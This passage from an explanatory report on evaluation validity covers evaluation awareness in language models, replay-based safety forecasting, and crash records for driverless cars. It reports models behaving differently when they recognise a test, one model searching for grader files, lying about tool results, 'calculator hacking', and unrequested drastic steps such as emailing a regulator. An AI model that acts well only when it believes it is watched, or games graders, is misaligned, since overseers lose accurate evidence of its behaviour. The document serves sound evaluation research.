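Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars (model years 2009 to 2016) in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the legal standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

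*EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB, explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate. The laboratory measured Volkswagen's cars accurately, but software in the cars detected the test, so testing a thousand more of them would only have produced a thousand more passes. Automotive Fleet reports that regulators uncovered the software after an independent analysis by researchers at West Virginia University. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software in its checks.

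After the merger, the clinic could reweight its old result because the sorter still treated each message as before. Reweighting could not have corrected the emissions test, because the cars responded to signs that they were being tested. Every laboratory run had those signs and ordinary journeys did not, so the laboratory results could not be used to estimate emissions on the road.

Many language models can recognise a test from its wording or setting without being programmed to, and they may behave differently when they do. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* both for a model's ability to recognise a test and for its stated belief that it is in one.

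### A limit on how far behaviour can differ

Let P be the distribution of everything the model receives in the test, and Q the distribution of everything it receives in real use. The *total variation distance* (TV) between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

If the name "Test Patient" appears on 10% of the clinic's test messages and on no real ones, the distance is at least 0.1.

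Now mix equal numbers of test and real cases and ask a classifier to say which is which. If it calls every case in A a test and every other case real, it is right with probability

½ · P(A) + ½ · [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ · [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best choice of A makes the last bracket equal to TV, so the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. It can only guess when TV is 0 and is always right when TV is 1. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the same result in terms of errors.

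The distance also limits how much the model's behaviour can differ. Let h(x) be the probability that the model does something, such as missing an urgent message, when it receives x. Then

|E_P[h(X)] − E_Q[h(X)]| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states this for any function with values between 0 and 1. The limit holds even for a model that looks for signs of a test, because any sign it could use is part of x. But h must stay the same, so the limit no longer applies if the vendor updates the model after the test. For an agent, x must also include what its tools return.

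Suppose the distance is 0.1. The best possible classifier is then right 55% of the time, little better than chance, so the test would seem very realistic. If the contract allows one failure in 1,000 conversations and the model never fails on the test distribution, its failure rate in use could still be 10%, a hundred times the limit. Guaranteeing that the model meets the limit would require a distance of at most 0.001, which means that no classifier could be right more than 50.05% of the time. Measuring even one classifier's accuracy that precisely would take nearly four million cases.

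*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information that the model's input gives about whether it is in a test:

difference in average loss ≤ B · √(2I)

B is the largest possible loss on one case, which is 1 if the evaluator only counts failures. I is the information the input reveals about whether the case is a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Keeping the difference below 0.001 requires the input to reveal less than a millionth of a bit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar calculation and concludes that any leak allows some difference in behaviour.

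These limits describe the worst case, and most shifts do much less damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper about models for tables of data, shows that two shifts of the same size can have opposite effects. Accuracy falls if the shift brings more of the cases the model gets wrong, and rises if it brings fewer. If every test message has last year's date and every real one has this year's, the distance is 1, yet the sorter's miss rate may be the same on both. An evaluator can usually hope that a shift has little to do with the model's mistakes, but not if the model responds to the signs of a test, because its behaviour then depends on the features that distinguish the test from real use.

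### Why a failed attempt to tell them apart proves little

Nobody can calculate the distance between a simulated conversation and real ones directly, so researchers see how well some classifier tells them apart. Often the classifier is the model under test. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that for any classifier with accuracy a,

TV ≥ 2a − 1

If the 62% accuracy is exact, the distance is therefore at least 0.24. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives lower bounds that account for sampling error.

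The inequality puts no upper limit on how much the test differs from real use. A classifier that guesses at random is right half the time even if the two have nothing in common. If one model can't tell them apart, a better model, or the same model with different instructions, still might.

Researchers often show the classifier one test transcript and one real one and ask which is the test. This is easier than judging a single transcript, because a clue in either one identifies both. An accuracy of *a* on such pairs guarantees only that the distance is at least *a* − 0.5, so 62% accuracy guarantees a distance of at least 0.12.

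### When recognising a test changes the result

A model can recognise a test without distorting the result. Suppose it takes a share s of test cases and a share t of real cases for tests. It fails at rate f₁ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate f₀ when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (s − t) · (f₀ − f₁)

Suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 30% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, and it fails 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 4% of the time when it isn't. Its overall failure rate is then 3.1% in the test and 3.85% in use. If it recognised every test conversation, its failure rate in the test would fall to 1%, about a quarter of the rate in use.

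Suspicion of being tested won't make a model behave differently in tests than in real use if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect what it does. Evaluators therefore need evidence about how suspicious the model is in each setting and whether suspicion changes its behavior.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest measure is how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Evaluators search its answers and written reasoning for such remarks, usually with another language model. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words, and it can't be used on reasoning that the developer hides. It may also count passing remarks that didn't affect what the model did.

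Evaluators can instead ask the model, after a conversation, whether it was a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while responding to the original prompt. The question may make it look for signs it had ignored. Evaluators also have to ask about real conversations, because a model that calls every conversation a test will otherwise appear to recognise all the tests.

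Showing a model a test transcript alongside a real one measures how well it can tell them apart when asked. In ordinary use the model has no second transcript for comparison, so the result is weak evidence of what it notices unprompted. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats spontaneous remarks about being tested as a lower bound on awareness and prompted comparisons as probably closer to an upper bound. It calls the measurement of evaluation awareness "an unsolved problem".

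Researchers also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a gap between these internal signs and what models stated. Researchers can check such methods on a positive control, a model known to behave differently in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that developers trained to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations.

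### Suspicion caused by the task or by the environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage AI safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*). AISI separates two causes of evaluation awareness. A model might suspect a test because of the *task*, such as a request to help make another AI less inclined to preserve itself, or because of the *environment*, such as tools whose outputs look fake.

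Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not make a test unrepresentative. If the same tasks come up in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so s equals t in the formula above and the difference is zero. At the clinic, a sorter built on a language model might take a message about a dramatic overdose for a test, but it would do the same if a real patient sent that message. Suspicion caused by the name "Test Patient" is different, because that name appears only in the test.

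The argument applies to each kind of task separately. High-stakes requests are rarer in real use than in safety tests, so overall the model will classify requests as possible tests more often during testing. An evaluator can still learn how the model responds to high-stakes requests if the real ones look the same as those in the tests. But a real request may come with months of project history that leads the model to classify it as genuine, and a short simulation can't supply that history.

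To isolate the effect of the environment, Souly and colleagues took real sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model summarised the task in each session, and they reran those tasks in a simulation. They built the simulation on Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the tool outputs for another, and closely copied Claude Code's tools and instructions to make it more convincing.

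Three Claude models then tried to pick the simulated session in each pair. Two did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulation contained opportunities for sabotage instead of ordinary coding tasks, the models usually recognised it as a simulation. They often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation, which suggests that they recognised the simulation from the task.

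In the sabotage tests, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Many of these remarks were hypothetical, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

The percentages above are averages over all attempts. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again, and it often did so after the tested model refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final attempts would therefore have given a lower rate of awareness.

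Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, and concluded that their simulation had mostly removed suspicion caused by the environment. Their evidence covers ordinary coding by the staff of one institute, and even with a result of 62% on pairs, the simulated cases could differ from real use enough to hide a rare failure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports their emphasis on the task. In its tests of open models, awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

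### Making simulated tests more realistic

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues reported two ways to make Petri's simulations more realistic. In one, the simulating model drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and chooses the one most like real use. The researchers then showed the tested model a simulation and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time.

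| Tested model | Chose the ordinary simulation | Chose the refined simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after refinement, the models usually recognised the real conversation. This was partly because the real conversations were 20 everyday chats from WildChat, a public collection, while the simulations staged situations in which a model might misbehave.

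The other method runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. On coding tests, this raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were too small to be statistically significant.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created 50 real coding sessions, starting each from its original first message. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each chose the re-creation less than 20% of the time. This result is much worse than AISI's, even though both studies held the task fixed. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the studies also used different sessions and instructions, so we can't tell the reason from this comparison.

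Refining the simulations made them more realistic but also moved them away from the situations the evaluators wanted to test. This drift was largest for GPT-5.5, where their score for following the plan fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had earned much of its original score by taking drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined simulations no longer set up the circumstances that led to them. The changes in score therefore don't measure how much the models' suspicion had affected their behaviour.

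An additional experiment shows that a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it can't tell a test from real use. On a judge's scale of stated awareness, Claude Opus 4.7's average fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1% after refinement, but it still picked the real conversation as the more realistic one in 89% of pairs.

### Comparing tests with ordinary prompts

A developer can check whether a model mentions tests more often in safety evaluations than in ordinary conversations. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) makes this comparison for the company's Beam model. A second language model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for statements that Beam was being tested. The ordinary conversations came from WildChat, so they only approximate the prompts that Beam's own users will send. OpenAI has done a similar comparison with replayed conversations.

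Beam mentioned tests at about the same rate in both settings, except in evaluations designed to trick it into breaking its rules. In those, it sometimes said that the user was attempting a *jailbreak*, the term for such a trick. Reflection expected this and thinks it may help Beam resist real attacks. The task itself causes this suspicion, since a real attacker's message could prompt the same remark.

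Equal rates are reassuring about s − t only if the model reports what it recognises. Reflection warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. In a separate test of DNA design, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but the searches suggest that it was considering how its work would be graded.

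Reflection also ran 320 simulated tests of whether Beam would weaken human control over it, and discarded those in which a judge thought the model had recognised the test. This makes sense if awareness affected only those tests. But if Beam recognised other tests without showing it, those tests remain in the results. The discarded tests may also have been unusual in other ways, for example by offering the clearest opportunities to misbehave.

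### Whether awareness changes behaviour

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence on this question mixed. It reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only a limited effect on the answers of open models that write out their reasoning. They compared answers that followed remarks about testing with answers that didn't, and also inserted text into the models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. A high rate of such remarks therefore doesn't show that a benchmark score is wrong.

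*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found that a model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to changes in its behaviour, although it studied those changes in depth in just one model. The kind of remark a model makes about being tested may matter more than the number of remarks. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models were more likely to comply with a request when they described it as a test of their capabilities, and it recommends that evaluators report different kinds of remark separately.

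Other experiments did find that models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) showed that models were less likely to take covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. Some of the apparent benefit of training against such actions may therefore have come from models recognising the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But this might also have made the model less wary of harmful requests in general.

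These results can all be right, because the models, tests and methods differed. Experiments that add or remove remarks also can't measure the effect of recognition that a model never states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes work in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test.

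An evaluator who suspects that the model uses a particular clue to recognize a test can measure that clue's effect. The clinic could run its 1,000 urgent messages through the sorter twice, once under the name "Test Patient" and once under ordinary names. If the sorter missed 15 the first time and 40 the second, the clinic would know the name affected the result. If it missed the same messages both times, the clinic could rule out the name, but not the other differences between its test and real use.

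## Testing on data from real use

Records of real use contain the cases people send, in roughly the right proportions, and few of the artificial details that lead a model to classify a conversation as a test. Researchers at OpenAI argue that private records of this kind provide the strongest evidence of how a new model will behave after release. A developer can replay old conversations with the new model before releasing it, but those conversations took place with a different model. Records made after release come from the new model itself, but by then users have already been exposed to the risk.

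### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI announced its replay method, *Deployment Simulation*, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply.
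2. Let the new model reply instead.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another language model count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

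For a sorter that handles one message at a time, a replay is the matched sample described earlier. The clinic could run last month's messages through a new version of the sorter and have nurses check the results. The last step turns the score into a forecast that later data can show to be wrong, which most tests don't do.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deceptive acts, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

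The sample left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It also left out conversations with attached files, like the clinic's faulty export, which dropped messages with photos. The results therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was right 92% of the time about whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time.

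These percentages mean that the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the baseline in 7. The cases come from three successive releases and include only types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nine of the predictions were retrospective. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

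A forecast of the actual rate is more useful than a forecast of its direction. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied:

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Old model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
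| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was for an 85% fall in this behavior, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

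Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and a test that the researchers had specified in advance found no overall advantage. It was closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

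OpenAI's researchers were testing their employer's method on data that outsiders can't see. As a precaution, they registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised the predictions afterwards to use a more realistic simulation, but did so before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, and both corrections made the simulation look worse against a baseline. They made one of these corrections after seeing the results, so they don't treat the simulation's narrow statistical advantage over challenging prompts as confirmed.

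The replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, and they conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. Misbehaviour that common would probably appear about 20 times in the sample, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This conclusion assumes that the audit always catches misbehaviour that appears ten times, and the main evidence for that is a single case, the calculator hacking it caught in retrospect.

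### Whether the model noticed the replay

Replayed conversations should be harder for a model to identify as tests than invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each type of traditional test. They also searched the model's reasoning for passages about how someone might oversee or grade it. Such passages appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of conversations from two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour.

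These results are encouraging, but GPT-5.2 was replaying users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2 itself. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast did use an older model's conversations, and GPT-5.4 stated that it was in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release. This is some evidence that the older replies didn't help the model recognise the test, although a model may recognise a test without saying so.

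### Assumptions behind a replay

A replay can produce a good forecast only if next month's users behave like last month's. It also assumes that replies by the old model don't affect the result, that any simulated tools behave like real ones, and that the grader is accurate. Williams and colleagues tested some of these assumptions by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2's release, and r(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

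r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures how far the replay software differs from the real product. The two can cancel out. If old conversations doubled the failure rate and the replay software halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

The replay software caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the system that generated the replayed answers and the one that serves real users, and say they have since fixed it.

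The factor of 2.5 combines the effects of different user requests and of an older model's replies in the old conversations, and the study doesn't separate the two. The study also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or how errors might build up over a long conversation. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

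The comparison also doesn't show what happens when a product changes a lot. If ChatGPT gained the ability to make payments, last month's conversations would contain no requests to pay anyone, which is the problem of missing coverage again. Even without such a change, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one release than from one release to the next, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

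Tool calls are hard to replay because their results depend on the outside world. A coding agent may read files and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex.

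A judge built on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real ending of each session from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. But the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this judge, and a better judge might still tell the two apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. The study also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with what happened after release.

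The study tests its graders less than the other parts of its method. The researchers reused grading prompts that OpenAI had validated for earlier reports, and applied the same ones before and after release. Suppose a grader detects only half of all failures. If the true failure rate is 20 per 100,000 both in the simulation and in use, the forecast and the later measurement will both be 10 per 100,000, so they will agree even though both are half the true rate. Some of the graders use the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss more of it if future models stopped revealing their intentions there.

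A replay is also a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses tests that try to provoke failures.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection mentioned earlier. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. The people who accepted in 2023 and 2024 may differ from today's users, and they talked to much weaker models.

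Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each answer the last message in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

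*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports further results from the same project, using five models. 95% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of about 11. The largest errors involved misbehaviour linked to tools and multi-step tasks. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting from the user.

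Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking was nearly the same as the one Anthropic's researchers had obtained with Petri's simulations. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal how models behave in high-stakes situations or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

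The WildChat results are useful to outsiders partly because OpenAI could check them against its private data. Nobody has published a similar check for another company's models, so an auditor who uses WildChat to forecast those models' failure rates doesn't know how large the forecast errors are.

### When accurate records don't support a comparison

Records made after release require no simulation, but they can still mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues, with automated driving as its main example, that people often treat records kept for regulators as if they were designed to compare systems.

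For years, California required companies testing driverless cars to report *disengagements*, times when a car left autonomous mode. A company could report fewer of them because its system was better, or because it tested on easier roads. The reports also left out some tests, such as those on private roads and in other states. The state agency that collects the reports describes them as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons of them.

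Federal crash reports have a similar problem. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but the reports don't include how far the companies' cars drove. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first has four times as many crashes but less than half as many per mile.

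Even comparing crashes per mile can mislead if the cars drive in different places. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where its robotaxis drive, and 6.71 in the parts of San Francisco where they do. If one company operated in each area and both companies' cars drove as well as the local humans, the San Francisco company's injury crash rate would be more than three times as high.

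The way companies fill in crash reports also affects which crashes a search finds. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 3,773 federal filings, which covered 2,450 separate crashes after duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope were removed. Waymo marks a crash as driverless by entering "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a code for a remote operator. In the period Jang studied most closely, searching for "None" found 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company.

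Towing is an equally poor guide to how serious a crash was. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to companies towing any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes' share of serious crashes look ten times as large as it is for human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained among the serious ones.

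Even without mileage, Jang could use these records to compare the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers under every definition he tried. This doesn't show that automated cars crash less often, because a fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes and still have many crashes overall.

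Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an *evaluation contract* before they use operational records to compare systems. The clinic's contract states what the sorter must do, whereas an evaluation contract states why the evidence supports a claim. It has to deal with five possible mismatches:

| Mismatch | What the evaluator must state |
|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question, and why the recorded events measure it |
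| Exposure | The miles, users or cases over which the events occurred |
| Domain | The conditions to which the claim applies |
| Capture | How people or software detect, classify and release the records |
| Governance | Who controls the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are |

Suppose a vendor tells the clinic that its sorter led to three complaints last year and a rival's led to twenty. An evaluation contract would require the vendor to explain why complaints are a good measure of missed emergencies, how many urgent messages each sorter handled, which patients sent them, how each hospital recorded complaints, and who chose the hospitals. The vendor may be unable to answer some of these questions if nobody kept records, so Lin and colleagues advise deciding what to log before a system goes into use. They propose a checklist of principles, which they haven't yet tried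 on a real evaluation.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's study of its own robotaxis addresses several of these mismatches. By June 2026 the robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities and on the same types of road. It weights each area by how much Waymo's cars drive there, as the clinic did with English and Spanish messages. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for them. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

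One remaining difference is that robotaxis often drive empty. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. In the worst case for Waymo, all its recorded injury crashes happened with passengers on board, and filling every car would roughly double its rate to 1.4, still 63% below the human estimate. If we also drop the correction for unreported human crashes, Waymo's rate is still about 45% lower.

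The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures may be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but a headline that gave only one would mislead readers.

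IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that this was based on about 555,000 miles. At Waymo's average rate in the study, 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles, less than one crash would be expected over that distance, so the result is almost no evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers in Austin. The study also excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate.

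### Monitoring a system in a hospital

A hospital can apply the same ideas to a system it already uses. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) builds on Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract and proposes three promises that a clinical system should keep.

The *reliability* promise is that the system's stated probabilities are accurate. If the sorter gives a hundred messages an 80% chance of being urgent, about 80 should be. Evaluators usually check this by grouping predictions into bands and calculating the *expected calibration error*:

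ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share urgent in band b − average predicted probability in band b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in band b and n is the total. If only 60 of those hundred messages were urgent, the band would contribute an error of 20 points, weighted by its share of all messages.

The *scope and equity* promise requires the vendor to state which patients the system is for and to report results for each important group. The *shift and uncertainty* promise is that the system becomes less confident on unfamiliar cases and passes them to a person. The vendor supplies the evidence, and the hospital verifies it once a year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. If results become clearly worse than they were at deployment, the hospital investigates, has the system recalibrated or retrained, or suspends it.

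This gives someone a duty to act, which many monitoring plans leave vague. But Kelly leaves each hospital to decide how much worse counts as a breach. Comparing the system with its own earlier results also can't reveal a fault present from the start, so the clinic would still need fixed limits, such as its 5% limit for Spanish messages. The shift promise is the hardest to rely on, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unfamiliar. Kelly illustrates the scheme with a prototype and past data from 1,068 patients at a Danish mental health service. This doesn't show whether hospitals would catch a failing system in time.

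Catching it in time is difficult because missed messages are hard to find. If the sorter misses 1.5% of the clinic's 5,000 urgent messages a year and raises false alarms on 10% of the other 95,000, it leaves about 85,600 messages unflagged, including 75 urgent ones. To find 15 of those 75, nurses would have to read about 17,000 unflagged messages. Waiting for complaints takes less work, but a patient who recovers or goes to hospital may never contact the clinic again. Nurses also see the sorter's flag before they judge a message, which may influence how they label it.

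Now suppose the miss rate rises to 4%. The sorter then misses about 17 urgent messages a month. Nurses who read 500 random unflagged messages each month can expect to find about one of these, up from about one every two months before the change. One extra miss could easily be chance, so several months may pass before anyone is sure something is wrong, and by then dozens of patients will have waited too long.

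The clinic doesn't need labels to watch for some warning signs, such as a change in the languages patients use or in the share of messages the sorter flags. It can also run a new version silently for a month while nurses continue to read every message. This tests the new version on current messages before any patient depends on it, although a month contains only about 400 urgent messages.

### Who has the data

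Waymo knows how far its cars drive and on which streets, and OpenAI knows what its users ask. Each has the best data for evaluating its own product but also benefits from a good result. Lin and colleagues call this the tension between access and independence. They recommend that companies explain how they collected and analysed the data, and let outsiders repeat the work through controlled access to it. They don't want to exclude companies from evaluations, because many comparisons would be impossible without company records.

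The IIHS study shows how much outsiders can learn when a company publishes enough data. IIHS chose its own methods, but it could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026). It had to rely on the mileage Waymo reported. According to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), IIHS concluded that the federal monitoring system could not keep track of a large expansion of driverless cars.

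Publishing conversations would expose users in a way that publishing mileage doesn't expose passengers. OpenAI's researchers suggest that companies check public collections of conversations against their private data and report how well the two agree. Outsiders would then know roughly how far to trust a forecast from the public data, though they would have to take the company's word for the comparison.

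The clinic has an advantage over most outside evaluators because it, not the vendor, holds its patients' messages. Its staff can test the sorter on the cases it meets in use without asking for access. But they aren't completely independent, because the manager who bought the sorter may not want to hear that it misses emergencies. Another clinic could repeat the test only if privacy rules allow it to read the messages.

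## From a sound test to a decision about use

Suppose a new version of the clinic's sorter passes a large matched test. It misses 1% of urgent English messages and 3% of urgent Spanish ones. With the mix of messages since the merger, it misses 1.8% overall, so it meets all three limits. But the clinic wants the sorter to help patients with urgent problems get care sooner, which also depends on how nurses respond to the flags and whether the software in daily use handles messages the same way as in the test.

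### Five inferences from a score

The psychometrician Michael Kane developed an account of validity for school and psychological tests on which validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. The same score can then be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this *argument-based* account to machine learning and write the general form as

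M(F) ∧ A → I

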